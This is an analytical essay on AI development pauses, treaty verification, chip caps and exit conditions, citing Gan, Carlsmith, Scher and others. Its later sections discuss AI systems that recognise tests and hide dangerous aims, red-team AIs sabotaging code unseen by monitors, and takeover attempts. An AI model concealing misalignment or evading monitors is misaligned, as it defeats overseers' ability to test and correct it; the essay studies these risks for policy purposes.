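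Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to the move from an older design to the transformer, which today's language models use, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. In the paper's experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power than the older design in a tiny run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern holds, a pause on larger runs would remove much of the benefit of new methods, and a developer with 1 percent of the leader's computing power would gain less from them than the table suggests. But the experiments were very small, and the 88 percent figure comes from extending their results to runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch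 AI also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in the computing power used to train them.

Carlsmith expects progress to slow if fewer people work on capabilities and they have fewer chips for experiments, but adds that AI systems doing the research could speed it up. He thinks a large group of countries that controlled chips could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous development for at least a few years.

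Catching up with a frozen frontier is also not yet a disaster if people were safely using models of that ability before the pause. The danger comes when the developer goes past it. At the eight-month rate, a developer with 10 percent of the leader's computing power would need another 27 months to reach the level the leader would have reached with a tenfold larger training run. Other countries would have that long to find the developer, or less if the developer's own models were speeding up its work.

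### Restarting at the old speed

A company that restarts with more chips can do the development it would have done anyway with a smaller share of them, and use the rest for safety instead of going faster. Gan, an economist, has worked out what this might achieve.

Gan presents the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast. It starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project judges that this would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and the company normally uses 50 percent of it for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

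If the company starts τ months late, the share of its computing power that it needs for capability research is

0.5 × 2^(−τ/6)

After a year, the company's supply of computing power has quadrupled, so one eighth of the new total equals half of the old. The company can then reach every milestone exactly 12 months later than it would have at full speed. In Gan's most cautious plan, it spends the first year entirely on safety research, then repeats the original 18 months with one eighth of its computing power on capabilities and seven eighths on safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

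The result depends on how productive safety research is. In the main version of the scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The plan leaves a 2 percent risk if research is that productive, and an 8 percent risk if it is only 69 percent as productive.

Gan also asks when a government could promise both that the hazard will never exceed about 5 percent a month and that no milestone will arrive more than a year late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve its hazard nearly six times. Even with every chip on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as in the main version, no plan could keep both promises. Nobody has measured this productivity,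 so a government could not tell whether it was below that threshold.

Two other assumptions matter as much. The first is that what researchers learn from early models will still work on later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless, Gan's plan would achieve both promised results only if safety research were more productive than the main version of the model assumes. The second is that a final system still under control when it is completed can help to align its successors. The 8 percent risk therefore excludes any loss of control after that point.

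### When catching up quickly adds danger

Suppose the company restarts after a year and puts half of its larger supply into capabilities, as before. It will pass through each later level faster than it would have without the pause. Whether this is worse depends on where the danger comes from, though most people who worry about overhang assume it is.

Gan considers a 12-month pause in which safety research achieves nothing. If the pause comes at the start, the wait adds only 0.028 to the total hazard, because the first model is not very dangerous. Faster progress afterwards removes 0.201, because the company spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 70 percent. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the company spends the extra year with a much more dangerous model.

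The calculation assumes that advancing from one level to the next is equally dangerous at any speed. Suppose that a stretch of development normally takes six months, with a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a step hazard of 0.1 for the whole stretch. The total hazard is 0.22. If the company covers the stretch in three months and each step is no more dangerous than before, the total falls to 0.16. But if the staff rush, skip tests and miss warning signs, so that the step hazard doubles, the total rises to 0.26.

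The second case seems more realistic for a large jump. Some tests take a fixed amount of time, and developers who skip intermediate models can't catch the faults that would have shown up in them. Carlsmith adds that the built-up progress could harm a society that has not adapted to it. But these dangers come from restarting too fast, and governments could limit the speed of a restart without giving up the pause.

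### Less time to answer a cheat

Computing power also builds up in countries that have agreed to pause together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If only the leader pauses, it can stop for about 12 months before the follower catches up, twice the original lag. At first, the follower gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, but it has fewer of these left to learn as it gets closer, so its progress slows.

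If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the follower would need less time to close it in secret the later it starts cheating, because it has more chips by then.

| Length of the joint pause | Time a cheating follower would then need to catch up | Chance of catastrophe if neither cheats |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 12 months | 80% |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 7% |

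Pauses of 36 and 48 months would cut the risk further, to 2.3 and 1.5 percent. So the agreement becomes harder to keep while a longer pause would still reduce the risk.

Inspectors have to catch a government that cheats before its secret advance succeeds. Gan gives each government illustrative payoffs of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, 1.0 if there is an open race and 0.6 if it waits while the other side advances. A government caught in time ends up in a race. At the start, inspectors have 12 months to catch it, and a 32 percent chance of doing so is enough to remove the gain from cheating. A secret advance is then worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, no more than complying. As the available time shrinks, they have to inspect more intensively to keep the same chance, which costs more. After 18.9 months, inspection costs more than the agreement is worth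 to the governments paying for it.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart after catching a cheat | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
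| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

The dates, including month 18.9, depend on invented payoffs and are too uncertain to plan a treaty around. The direction of the result is much better supported, because the available time shrank in every variation Gan tried. Rivals that are nearly equal have the least time. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan would need much cheaper inspection than the example assumes, or much slower growth in computing power.

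The model favours agreements by treating cheating as deterred even though a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would require inspections about six times as intensive, which would cost more than three times the most the governments would pay. The model also treats each review date separately, but governments that expected the agreement to fail in month 19 might start preparing to leave it in month 12.

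The low risk estimates also assume that the first country to finish makes both safe. If each instead completes its own development, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, because the trailing country's safety work is weaker. A joint pause may therefore achieve little unless the countries also share what they learn about safety.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

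Gan's payoffs describe a prisoner's dilemma. Without inspection, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith thinks the real situation could be closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter does best by cooperating if they expect the others to cooperate, and by going after a hare if they don't.

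In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, and 60 percent if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual chance is 10 percent. If the rival is going to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too, because winning lowers the risk of extinction and leaves your country in charge if people survive. But if the rival is going to wait, rushing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50. Carlsmith argues that rushing can easily be a bad choice in that case, even if no treaty punishes it.

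Whether it is a bad bargain depends on what the government wants. If extinction counts as 0 and a world led by one's own country counts as 1, rushing while the rival waits is worth 0.5. If both wait, the result is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared world, so waiting is better if that value is above about 0.56. A government that would be fairly content to share power is in a stag hunt. One that values a shared world less than half as much as a world it leads is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it accepts all three of Carlsmith's risk figures.

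Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result with a more general model. (Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a prohibition, is a co-author.) Two countries each choose whether to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause, with none. The best choice depends on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain they are about what it takes to build superintelligence, and how bad a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. Depending on these values, the model has four kinds of outcome:

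- Both countries pause out of self-interest.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each will pause if it trusts the other to do so, as in a stag hunt.
- The leader pauses, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

If the countries are level, a joint pause gives each an even chance of eventually winning safely. Counting a safe win as 1, that chance is worth 0.5. A country that races while the other pauses has a 15% chance of catastrophe and is otherwise sure to win. If a catastrophe is C times as bad as a safe win is good, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so pausing is better when C is above about 2.3. Anyone who thinks loss of control could mean extinction would surely put C higher than that, but a government that expects only a serious accident might not.

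Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are growing more worried about the danger, citing open letters and opinion polls. In one poll, 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is shown to be safe and controllable. This is reasonable evidence of what the public thinks, but much weaker evidence of what the few people who would decide whether to race think. Their model also assumes that a pause removes all the risk, and it leaves out the difficulty of checking that the other side has paused.

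A pause could rely less on inspectors if governments believed that a secret advance was dangerous enough. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that a secret advance by one country raises the chance of catastrophe only from 10 to 20 percent. If it raised the chance above 34 percent, with the other payoffs unchanged, a successful secret advance would be worth less than complying. Neither government would then want to cheat, and the shrinking time to catch up would matter much less.

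But both governments have to believe this. Carlsmith points out that a country that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever the others do. A very frightened country may also be easy to exploit. When Gan uses the scenario's figure of an 80 percent risk from racing, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race. Its threat to restart would therefore not deter the rival. Six months of safety research make a race less deadly and the threat believable, but the agreement can then hold only from about month 6 to month 10.

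In a stag hunt, each side does best to cooperate only if it expects the other to, so a government that announces that its rival is bound to cheat gives the rival a reason to do so. This is a good reason to seriously offer a pause, but not to trust the other side without checking.

### Limiting chip production

The most direct way to stop computing power from building up is to make fewer chips. In Gan's model of agreements, the time a cheat needs to catch up shrinks because computing power keeps growing. If that growth stopped, the catch-up time would stop shrinking. Barnett thinks it would be considerably easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. Inspectors could track new chips by watching a few factories, which would intrude very little on ordinary people.

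How tightly to restrict chips depends on how much use of AI countries are willing to give up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI that lets factories keep making chips under supervision. They say that if countries dismantled the existing chips and the supply chain, anyone who broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against this so that people could keep using today's AI. A cap on production would be a compromise that let existing services continue but not grow much.

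A cap would also remove the surplus computing power that lets Gan's cautious restart use only a small share of a company's supply. A company whose supply had not grown would still need half of it to repeat its original path, leaving less for safety. The loss is fairly small in a version of the model where all the danger is state hazard. With fast growth in computing power, the plan works if safety research is 3 percent more productive than the minimum any plan could need. With no growth, safety research must be 17 percent more productive than that minimum.

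The political side effects could be worse. A cap would favour the countries and companies that already had the most chips, and whoever allocated new ones would have a lot of influence over everyone else. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. A long public negotiation over a cap could therefore speed up the growth in chip stocks that the cap was meant to stop.

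### Restricting research

Limits on chips become less effective over time if methods keep improving. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and bans more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Suppose that 16 is only just low enough to be safe, and that methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. The safe number would fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. During the third year it would fall below one, and inspectors would have to track every chip. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, this would happen in the second year. Developers might also learn to train one large model across many small sites, each within the limit. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic this would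 create, which would put many more people under surveillance.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They are concerned about sudden advances as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years' progress, and another such discovery might come without warning. Someone might also find a completely different way to build AI that needs few chips. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research.

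Besides interviewing researchers, governments could protect whistleblowers and allow only approved training methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so inspectors would not have to watch everyone. But if AI systems could do the research themselves, watching people would be of little use.

Enforcement is much harder between rival countries. A country can see a rival's data centre from above, but not a small team testing ideas on a few chips. Carlsmith compares this to the treaty against biological weapons, which the Soviet Union broke by running a huge secret programme for years. He thinks that being highly confident nobody anywhere was doing forbidden research would require "extremely scary" surveillance, much worse than anything needed to control chips. If countries can't check one another, each may continue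 its research in secret because it assumes the others are doing the same.

Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, since one to ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. That is a strong argument against letting the companies carry on, but a less convincing defence of monitoring researchers for decades, because a government could misuse its monitoring powers long before anyone built a superintelligence. Restricting only large experiments and publication would be less effective, but it would slow the spread of new methods without monitoring what people do on their own computers.

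### Releasing capacity in stages

Governments could also let the chips build up but control how quickly companies use them after the pause. They could cap the share of computing power that goes to capability research, as in Gan's cautious restart, and raise the cap gradually.

The cap would have to be very low after a long pause. If computing power had doubled every six months for two years, a company could repeat its old pace with about 3 percent of its supply instead of 50. If better methods had also made each chip eight times as effective, 0.4 percent would be enough. After a five-year pause with the same growth in computing power and no better methods, the figure would be about 0.05 percent. The company would use its remaining chips for customers and safety research, but it could switch them to capability research at any time. A company that broke a 0.4 percent cap by going back to 50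 percent would be using 125 times its allowance, so inspectors might have only days to notice. A very low cap is therefore safe only if inspectors can monitor chips continuously, or if the owners have physically disconnected most of them.

Inspectors would also have to tell safety research from capability research, which Gan admits is harder than telling training from ordinary use. A company could describe almost any experiment with a new model as a safety test. Limiting the size of each training run and requiring a gap between runs would be simpler, although a company could still do a lot of research in many small experiments.

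This kind of control needs less surveillance of individuals than a ban on research, but it gives great power to whoever sets the cap. Within one country, a regulator can hold that power without building any AI, as aviation regulators approve aircraft without making them. Carlsmith worries most that no neutral body could do the same for rival countries. Those countries might put all development into one joint project, or the strongest might impose the limits by force, and either could leave a few people in control of the world's most powerful technology. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. But companies and governments would then know when the limits will end, so they would have a reason to stockpile chips unless the cap had already risen close to what they could use.

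## What should be shown before a pause ends, and who would decide?

Governments that release chips in stages can control how fast companies restart, but somebody must first decide to allow a restart. The exit condition is what people must show or agree on before they lift the pause. If nobody can meet it, the pause becomes a permanent ban, and if it is vague, whoever most wants to restart can claim to have met it.

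### Consensus, a track record or a cap on risk

The best-known condition comes from the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Scher and colleagues, who quote the Statement in their draft treaty for MIRI, would themselves require researchers to have a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and countries to agree on the methods. The work would then resume in a monitored joint project. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, instead caps the risk in any one month, and outside assessors judge whether development stays below the cap.

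| Proposal | What people must show or agree | How measurable it is | Who could block a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Surveys could measure both, but the signatories set no threshold | No named body; in practice, a large minority of scientists or an unconvinced public |
| Scher and colleagues | Years of solved alignment problems, agreed methods and a monitored joint project | Partly, if experts agree which problems matter and what counts as solving them | Probably the United States or China, through the treaty's council |
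| AI Futures Project | A monthly risk below a cap, in the view of outside assessors | The cap is a precise number, but the risk is only an estimate | Assessors and national regulators, and in a dispute the American and Chinese leaders |

Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. A government could repeat the survey every year, but it would have to decide whom to ask and how much disagreement to accept. If a two-thirds majority were enough, a third of the experts might still expect a catastrophe. Many of those who know the leading models best also work for companies that would profit from a restart.

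Public support is a separate matter from safety, because people could reject a perfectly safe system that would take their jobs or change their country in ways they did not want. Public support is also hard to establish, because the risk falls on everyone and a poll of Americans doesn't measure whether people in Nigeria accept that risk.

A record of solved problems would be better evidence than a survey, particularly if researchers had predicted the results of their experiments. But Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If so, the record could never include the problems that matter most.

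Nobody can measure the monthly risk from a system that has not yet caused a catastrophe, although the cap on risk looks like the most exact requirement. A monthly cap also doesn't limit the total risk over time. At 1 percent a month, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 70 percent, and at 0.1 percent a month it is about 11 percent. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, roughly estimates a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry it out. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about 0.14 percent a month.

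### How many clean trials are enough?

Whichever condition governments chose, much of the evidence would come from tests. Suppose the company puts its research system through n independent trials, and the system has a chance p of doing something dangerous in each. The chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1 percent and n at 3,000, the chance of seeing no failures is about 5 percent. After 3,000 clean trials, regulators can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, meaning that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing. This is different from a 95 percent chance that the system is safe, which also depends on how likely it was to be safe before testing.

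As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n, so 3,000 clean trials rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the system fails once, the company needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a system that took 10,000 risky decisions a day would fail about ten times a day. To keep the chance of any failure below 1 percent over 10 million such decisions, the rate would have to be below one in a billion, and showing that by testing alone would take three billion trials without a failure. Computers could run that many simple tests, but they could not easily create that many realistic opportunities to take over a company's network.

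A company can also pass by trying repeatedly. If the true failure rate is 0.1 percent and the changes staff make after each failed run don't lower it, the company still has about an even chance of getting a clean run of 3,000 tests within 14 attempts. Regulators would therefore need to see every attempt.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials are variations on 30 situations, and the system does much the same thing in every version of a situation, the company has in effect run 30 trials, which would rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent. An outside team that invents its own situations may add more evidence than another 10,000 trials from the company's usual list.

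### Systems that recognise a test

Adding trials achieves even less if the system can tell trials from real work. Suppose the research system has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous hidden aim, and that such a system misbehaves only when it takes the work to be real. If it mistakes one trial in 1,000 for real work, 3,000 clean trials lower the chance that it is dangerous from 10 percent to about half a percent. If it makes that mistake once in 100,000 trials, the same 3,000 lower the chance only to 9.7 percent. If it never makes that mistake, no number of trials helps. The realism of the trials therefore matters much more than their number.

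Kokotajlo expects this problem with very capable agents, which might realise that they are misaligned and conceal it until they no longer need to. He thinks there is a large class of catastrophic faults that nobody can simply test for.

One kind of test does not depend on the system behaving honestly. The company can train other AIs to attack its safeguards, for instance by sabotaging code without the monitors noticing, and strengthen the safeguards whenever an attack succeeds. These AIs have no reason to hold back if they recognise the test, because they are trained to attack. Kokotajlo thinks this could work for AI of about human ability, since human experts can still judge what the right behaviour would have been. But the results cover only kinds of attack that somebody has thought of, and only attackers about as capable as the ones the company has trained, whereas a superintelligence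 would be a more capable attacker.

Researchers can study a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Kokotajlo hopes that a couple of years of this work, with huge investment, would produce something like a textbook on how training gives an AI its concept of honesty and makes it act on that concept. He says even this would not prove that the AI would stay honest in a situation nobody had been able to test.

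### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that the methods can be tested only before an AI is able to overpower humanity, but have to work on the first attempt once it is. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch. Tests of a system that has no chance of taking over show only how it behaves under that condition. There are therefore no earlier trials of the critical situation, and the formula gives no upper limit on the chance of failure.

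Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Before the first Moon landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew their lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface, leaving only the last part of the descent untried. A company could similarly put its AI system in a sealed copy of the company's network and let it think that it had gained control. This would be worth doing, but a superintelligence, unlike the Moon, might behave differently during a rehearsal.

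Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is most convincing if the ability to take over arrives suddenly. If it grows slowly, weaker systems may attack and fail, as the agents that targeted Hugging Face did, and people can learn from those failures. However, such warnings come only from systems that act before they can succeed. If the warnings stopped, the systems might have become safe, or they might have become better at waiting until they could succeed.

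### Letting the tests choose the date

Bostrom considers a version of his timing model in which the launch depends on test results rather than a date fixed in advance. People keep testing the finished system and go on working until the results are good enough to launch it.

Testing could bring a large gain, as a simplified example with his death rate of 2.5 percent a year shows. Suppose there is an even chance that the system has a fatal flaw, which safety researchers have a 10 percent chance of removing each year. Without tests, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years, as before, which gives someone alive today about a 64 percent chance of living through a safe launch. With a perfect test, people launch at once if the system is sound, and otherwise as soon as the researchers have removed the flaw. This raises the chance to about 90 percent. The researchers make the same progress on average, but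 people never wait unnecessarily or launch a flawed system.

A perfect test would have to distinguish a sound system from one that behaves well only during tests, and no behavioural test can reliably do that with a very capable system. If the test cannot detect a quarter of the possible flaws, and people launch at the first clean result, the chance falls to about 80 percent. If it cannot detect more than about 64 percent of them, launching then is worse than ignoring the tests and waiting 9.4 years.

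People could use an imperfect test more cautiously. If the test cannot detect half of the possible flaws, a clean result at the start lowers the risk from 50 percent to 33 percent. On Bostrom's figures, they should not launch until the risk is down to about 19 percent, which would take about another five and a half years. A politician would find it very hard to explain that wait when every test had come back clean.

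Fixing the flaws that tests find may also make the tests less informative. If the staff train the system until it stops failing a test, they may have removed the flaw or only taught the system to recognise the test. They could keep some tests out of training and use each one only once, but they would soon run out of good ones.

### Why approval is harder than stopping

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", or stopping development, from "green-lighting", or approving the next step once it is safe enough. Some advocates of a pause plan only for red-lighting and expect to work out green-lighting after the situation has stabilised. Carlsmith considers this a serious omission, partly because governments are less likely to adopt a halt that comes with no plan for ending it. He accepts that a halt without such a plan could still be worth having at first if further progress were dangerous enough.

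Inspectors need much more information to approve a company's next model than to check that the company has stopped. To check that it has stopped, they mainly need to know where its chips are and what sort of work the chips are doing. To approve the next model, they may need to know how the company will train it, on what data and with what safeguards, all of which would be valuable to a competitor.

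Within one country, that problem looks manageable. A company could submit a safety case to a regulator that builds no AI and must keep the contents secret. Carlsmith thinks safety cases for dangerous AI should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that the system met clear standards.

Rival countries have no such neutral party. If the United States took its safety case to an international body with some Chinese staff, American officials would probably assume that the secrets in the case would reach Beijing immediately. Officials who also suspected China of running a secret AI project would expect each disclosure to help it. If algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed every eight months, a secret developer with 10 percent of the leader's computing power needs about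 27 months to catch up. A leaked method that halved the computing power needed would cut this to about 19 months. A thorough international approval process could therefore shorten the pause.

The AI Futures Project would have companies publish everything about their research except the model weights, so that outsiders could, as Kokotajlo told Axios, "check the AI company's homework". This would also give safety researchers far more to work with. But the leading country would give up its lead in methods, which its security officials would hate, and anyone running a secret project could read the same papers.

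Kokotajlo would accept confidential auditors as a weaker substitute. He worries that companies or governments might corrupt them, and that auditors who cannot discuss what they see with anyone else will miss things. Outside evaluators already face limits on what they can share. In the forum post *total research transparency would be nice*, someone who had just spent months informing the public about loss-of-control risk at AI companies complains that evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance everything they want to publish.

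Countries could also put the work into one joint project, as Scher and colleagues propose, and so have fewer secrets from each other. Or one coalition could impose the rules on its rivals and give them no part in approvals. This would leak less information, but Carlsmith fears the concentration of power it would require. He also suggests that AI might help with verification. In principle, an AI examiner could read a secret safety case, answer one agreed question and then delete itself. However, both governments would have to trust the examiner, and checking whether it is trustworthy is a smaller version of the problem they were trying to solve.

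### Who settles a disagreement?

Two governments with access to all the same facts might still interpret them differently. *AI 2040* gives an example set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. This would be very valuable, but existing safety cases rely on studying a model before its release, and a model that kept learning could pick up new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators and the outside assessors want it banned. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

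The forum essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this would inform a power struggle but does not provide a procedure for deciding. Under the plan, each country could destroy much of the other's newer computing power. Before accepting that, a government would want to know how it could settle a dispute without destroying the other country's computing power.

One of the plan's authors replied that transparency, even with no fixed procedure, would be a big improvement on the present, and invited the critic to suggest something better. The critic answered that nuclear deterrence depends partly on radar that can clearly detect a launch, whereas the warning of a dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree. The reply is a fair defence of the plan against doing nothing. But the critic is right that the plan lacks a fixed procedure, and this matters most at the end of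 a pause, when one government may want to go ahead and the other may not.

Scher and colleagues name a decision-maker, an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China. They keep it small so that the parties can change the rules quickly. A simple default would forbid the next step until both agree. A trailing country might then refuse approval just to gain time to catch up, or demand a trade concession in return for its vote. But without the default, either country could restart on its own judgement, and the agreement would do little to constrain either of them.

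The number of approvals required also affects how often a body blocks safe steps or approves unsafe ones. Suppose each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of approving a safe step and a 20 percent chance of approving an unsafe one, and all must approve. Two reviewers would approve 81 percent of safe steps and 4 percent of unsafe ones. Five would approve only 59 percent of safe steps, but almost no unsafe ones. These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If they all read the same company report and it leaves out a danger, five reviewers may be hardly better than one at catching it.

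### One permission or many?

The Statement's signatories describe a single decision to lift the ban on development once the conditions hold. Carlsmith prefers a pause at each new level of capability, which would require companies to get new permission for every step.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the AI Futures Project's plan, outlines it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would raise a ceiling on AI capability together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as able as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment. They would give AI final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons only when they were very certain that it was fully aligned. They would need still stronger evidence before going on to superintelligence, and Alexander thinks they should wait until 2100 if the AIs estimate that it will take that long. Kokotajlo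 says governments could keep extending the pause if alignment remained unsolved.

If a regulator gives permission in steps, the evidence for each step has to establish less. The regulator can study a system slightly less capable than the one in question, whereas giving one final permission would mean judging systems that nobody has yet designed. Drug companies similarly test a new drug on a few dozen people before they give it to thousands. Bostrom also notes that there may be no single moment at which somebody launches a superintelligence, in which case it would be unclear when to give a final permission.

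The kind of evidence can change from level to level too. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four types:

- Inability: the system is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- Control: safeguards would stop it even if it tried.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to believe judge that it is safe.

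Ordinary tests can support the argument that a system is unable to do something dangerous fairly well, if the system is not hiding what it can do. For systems at the level of top human experts, the AI Futures Project relies mainly on control. Neither argument would work for a superintelligence, so regulators would have to rely on trustworthiness or deference. Tests of behaviour are much weaker evidence for those, so passing every earlier checkpoint would not show that a company could pass the last one.

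Permissions granted one at a time can also add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted all at once. Ten steps with a 1 percent risk each carry a total risk of nearly 10 percent. If governments wanted to keep the total to 1 percent, each step could carry only about 0.1 percent. Showing a risk that low by testing alone would take about 3,000 independent trials of the entire step without a failure, which no company can run. Each decision also brings new pressure to approve, since a model only slightly better than the last never seems like the one to refuse. A fixed risk budget for the whole series, like the lifetime budget for a system that rewrites itself, would limit the total risk.

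They would also need to define what counts as a step. Carlsmith warns against treating capability as a single scale, because a system may be brilliant at biology but poor at planning, or the reverse. A company could make a model far more dangerous without raising its average score. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends formal checkpoints, along with reports at regular intervals, when computing power crosses a threshold, and when staff detect a worrying capability. Using several triggers makes a dangerous change less likely to be missed. Both senior managers and technical staff could call an emergency halt.

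Repeated permissions seem better than a single one, because people learn something between decisions. But they help little at the step where a system first becomes able to take over, because regulators would need nearly as much confidence for that step as for a single final permission.

### How high should the standard be?

Waiting for a formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement could make extinction more likely, judging by Carlsmith's figures for other disasters. Alexander adds that an agreement to pause may not last. He notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, and that the American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons lapsed after a few decades. If a safety standard takes 50 years to meet and the agreement collapses after 15, development may restart with no standard in place.

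The right standard can also change during a pause. Suppose another year of research would lower the risk of the next step from 5 percent to 4. Suppose also that a secret project has a 3 percent chance of overtaking the approved one during that year, and that its system would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Waiting removes about 1 percentage point of risk and adds about 1.5, so people should go ahead at 5 percent. Carlsmith accepts this sort of reasoning and says the standards might have to change if unapproved projects were catching up.

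Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that industries such as nuclear power take strict measures against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a strong reason not to restart at a 10 percent risk while research can still easily lower it. The reason is weaker if someone else would otherwise restart at a 50 percent risk.

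The people who judge whether something is "good enough" often want the answer to be yes. An official might exaggerate a rival's secret project to justify going ahead, and the evidence would probably be classified. The AI Futures Project imagines that its own plan could fail in this way, among others, if regulators defer too much to the companies or if leaders who want their project to succeed underestimate the risks in the safety cases they approve. In *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the main worry is that a harmful design will get through all the safeguards.

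In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares says that people who work with AIs on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer will probably be to give up on anything like current methods, and that people will push on regardless. Kokotajlo reports a similar view among MIRI's staff, who expect decision-makers to approve designs that only seem aligned, well before AI is good enough to help with the harder problems. Kokotajlo is more hopeful that the work could succeed with enough time, but he does not expect the world to take that time.

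This objection works against a vague standard, but not necessarily against an attainable one. "Adequate evidence of safety" leaves the judge to decide what counts as adequate. A rule could instead require that trained attackers fail to escape in a stated number of attempts, that an outside team find every fault another team has planted, and that the estimated risk stay below a stated figure. A company might be able to meet that rule, but it would be hard to argue its way past the rule without meeting it. Even a very high standard, such as broad expert consensus, leaves room for motivated judgement, because somebody has to decide whether the consensus is broad enough, and a government in a hurry can appoint the experts.

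The choice of assessors matters as much as the rule. If an unsafe system has a 20 percent chance of getting past any one assessor, and the company may approach five and use the most favourable report, the chance that at least one approves the system is about 67 percent. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could shop around for the best rating, and many of the top-rated securities proved nearly worthless. Regulators should therefore assign assessors themselves, pay them from a common fund and publish every estimate. They should also fix the standard before anyone knows which company's system will face it. If the standard later proves too strict, they can relax it for future systems, but not for one that has just failed.

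## Once lifted, could a pause be put back?

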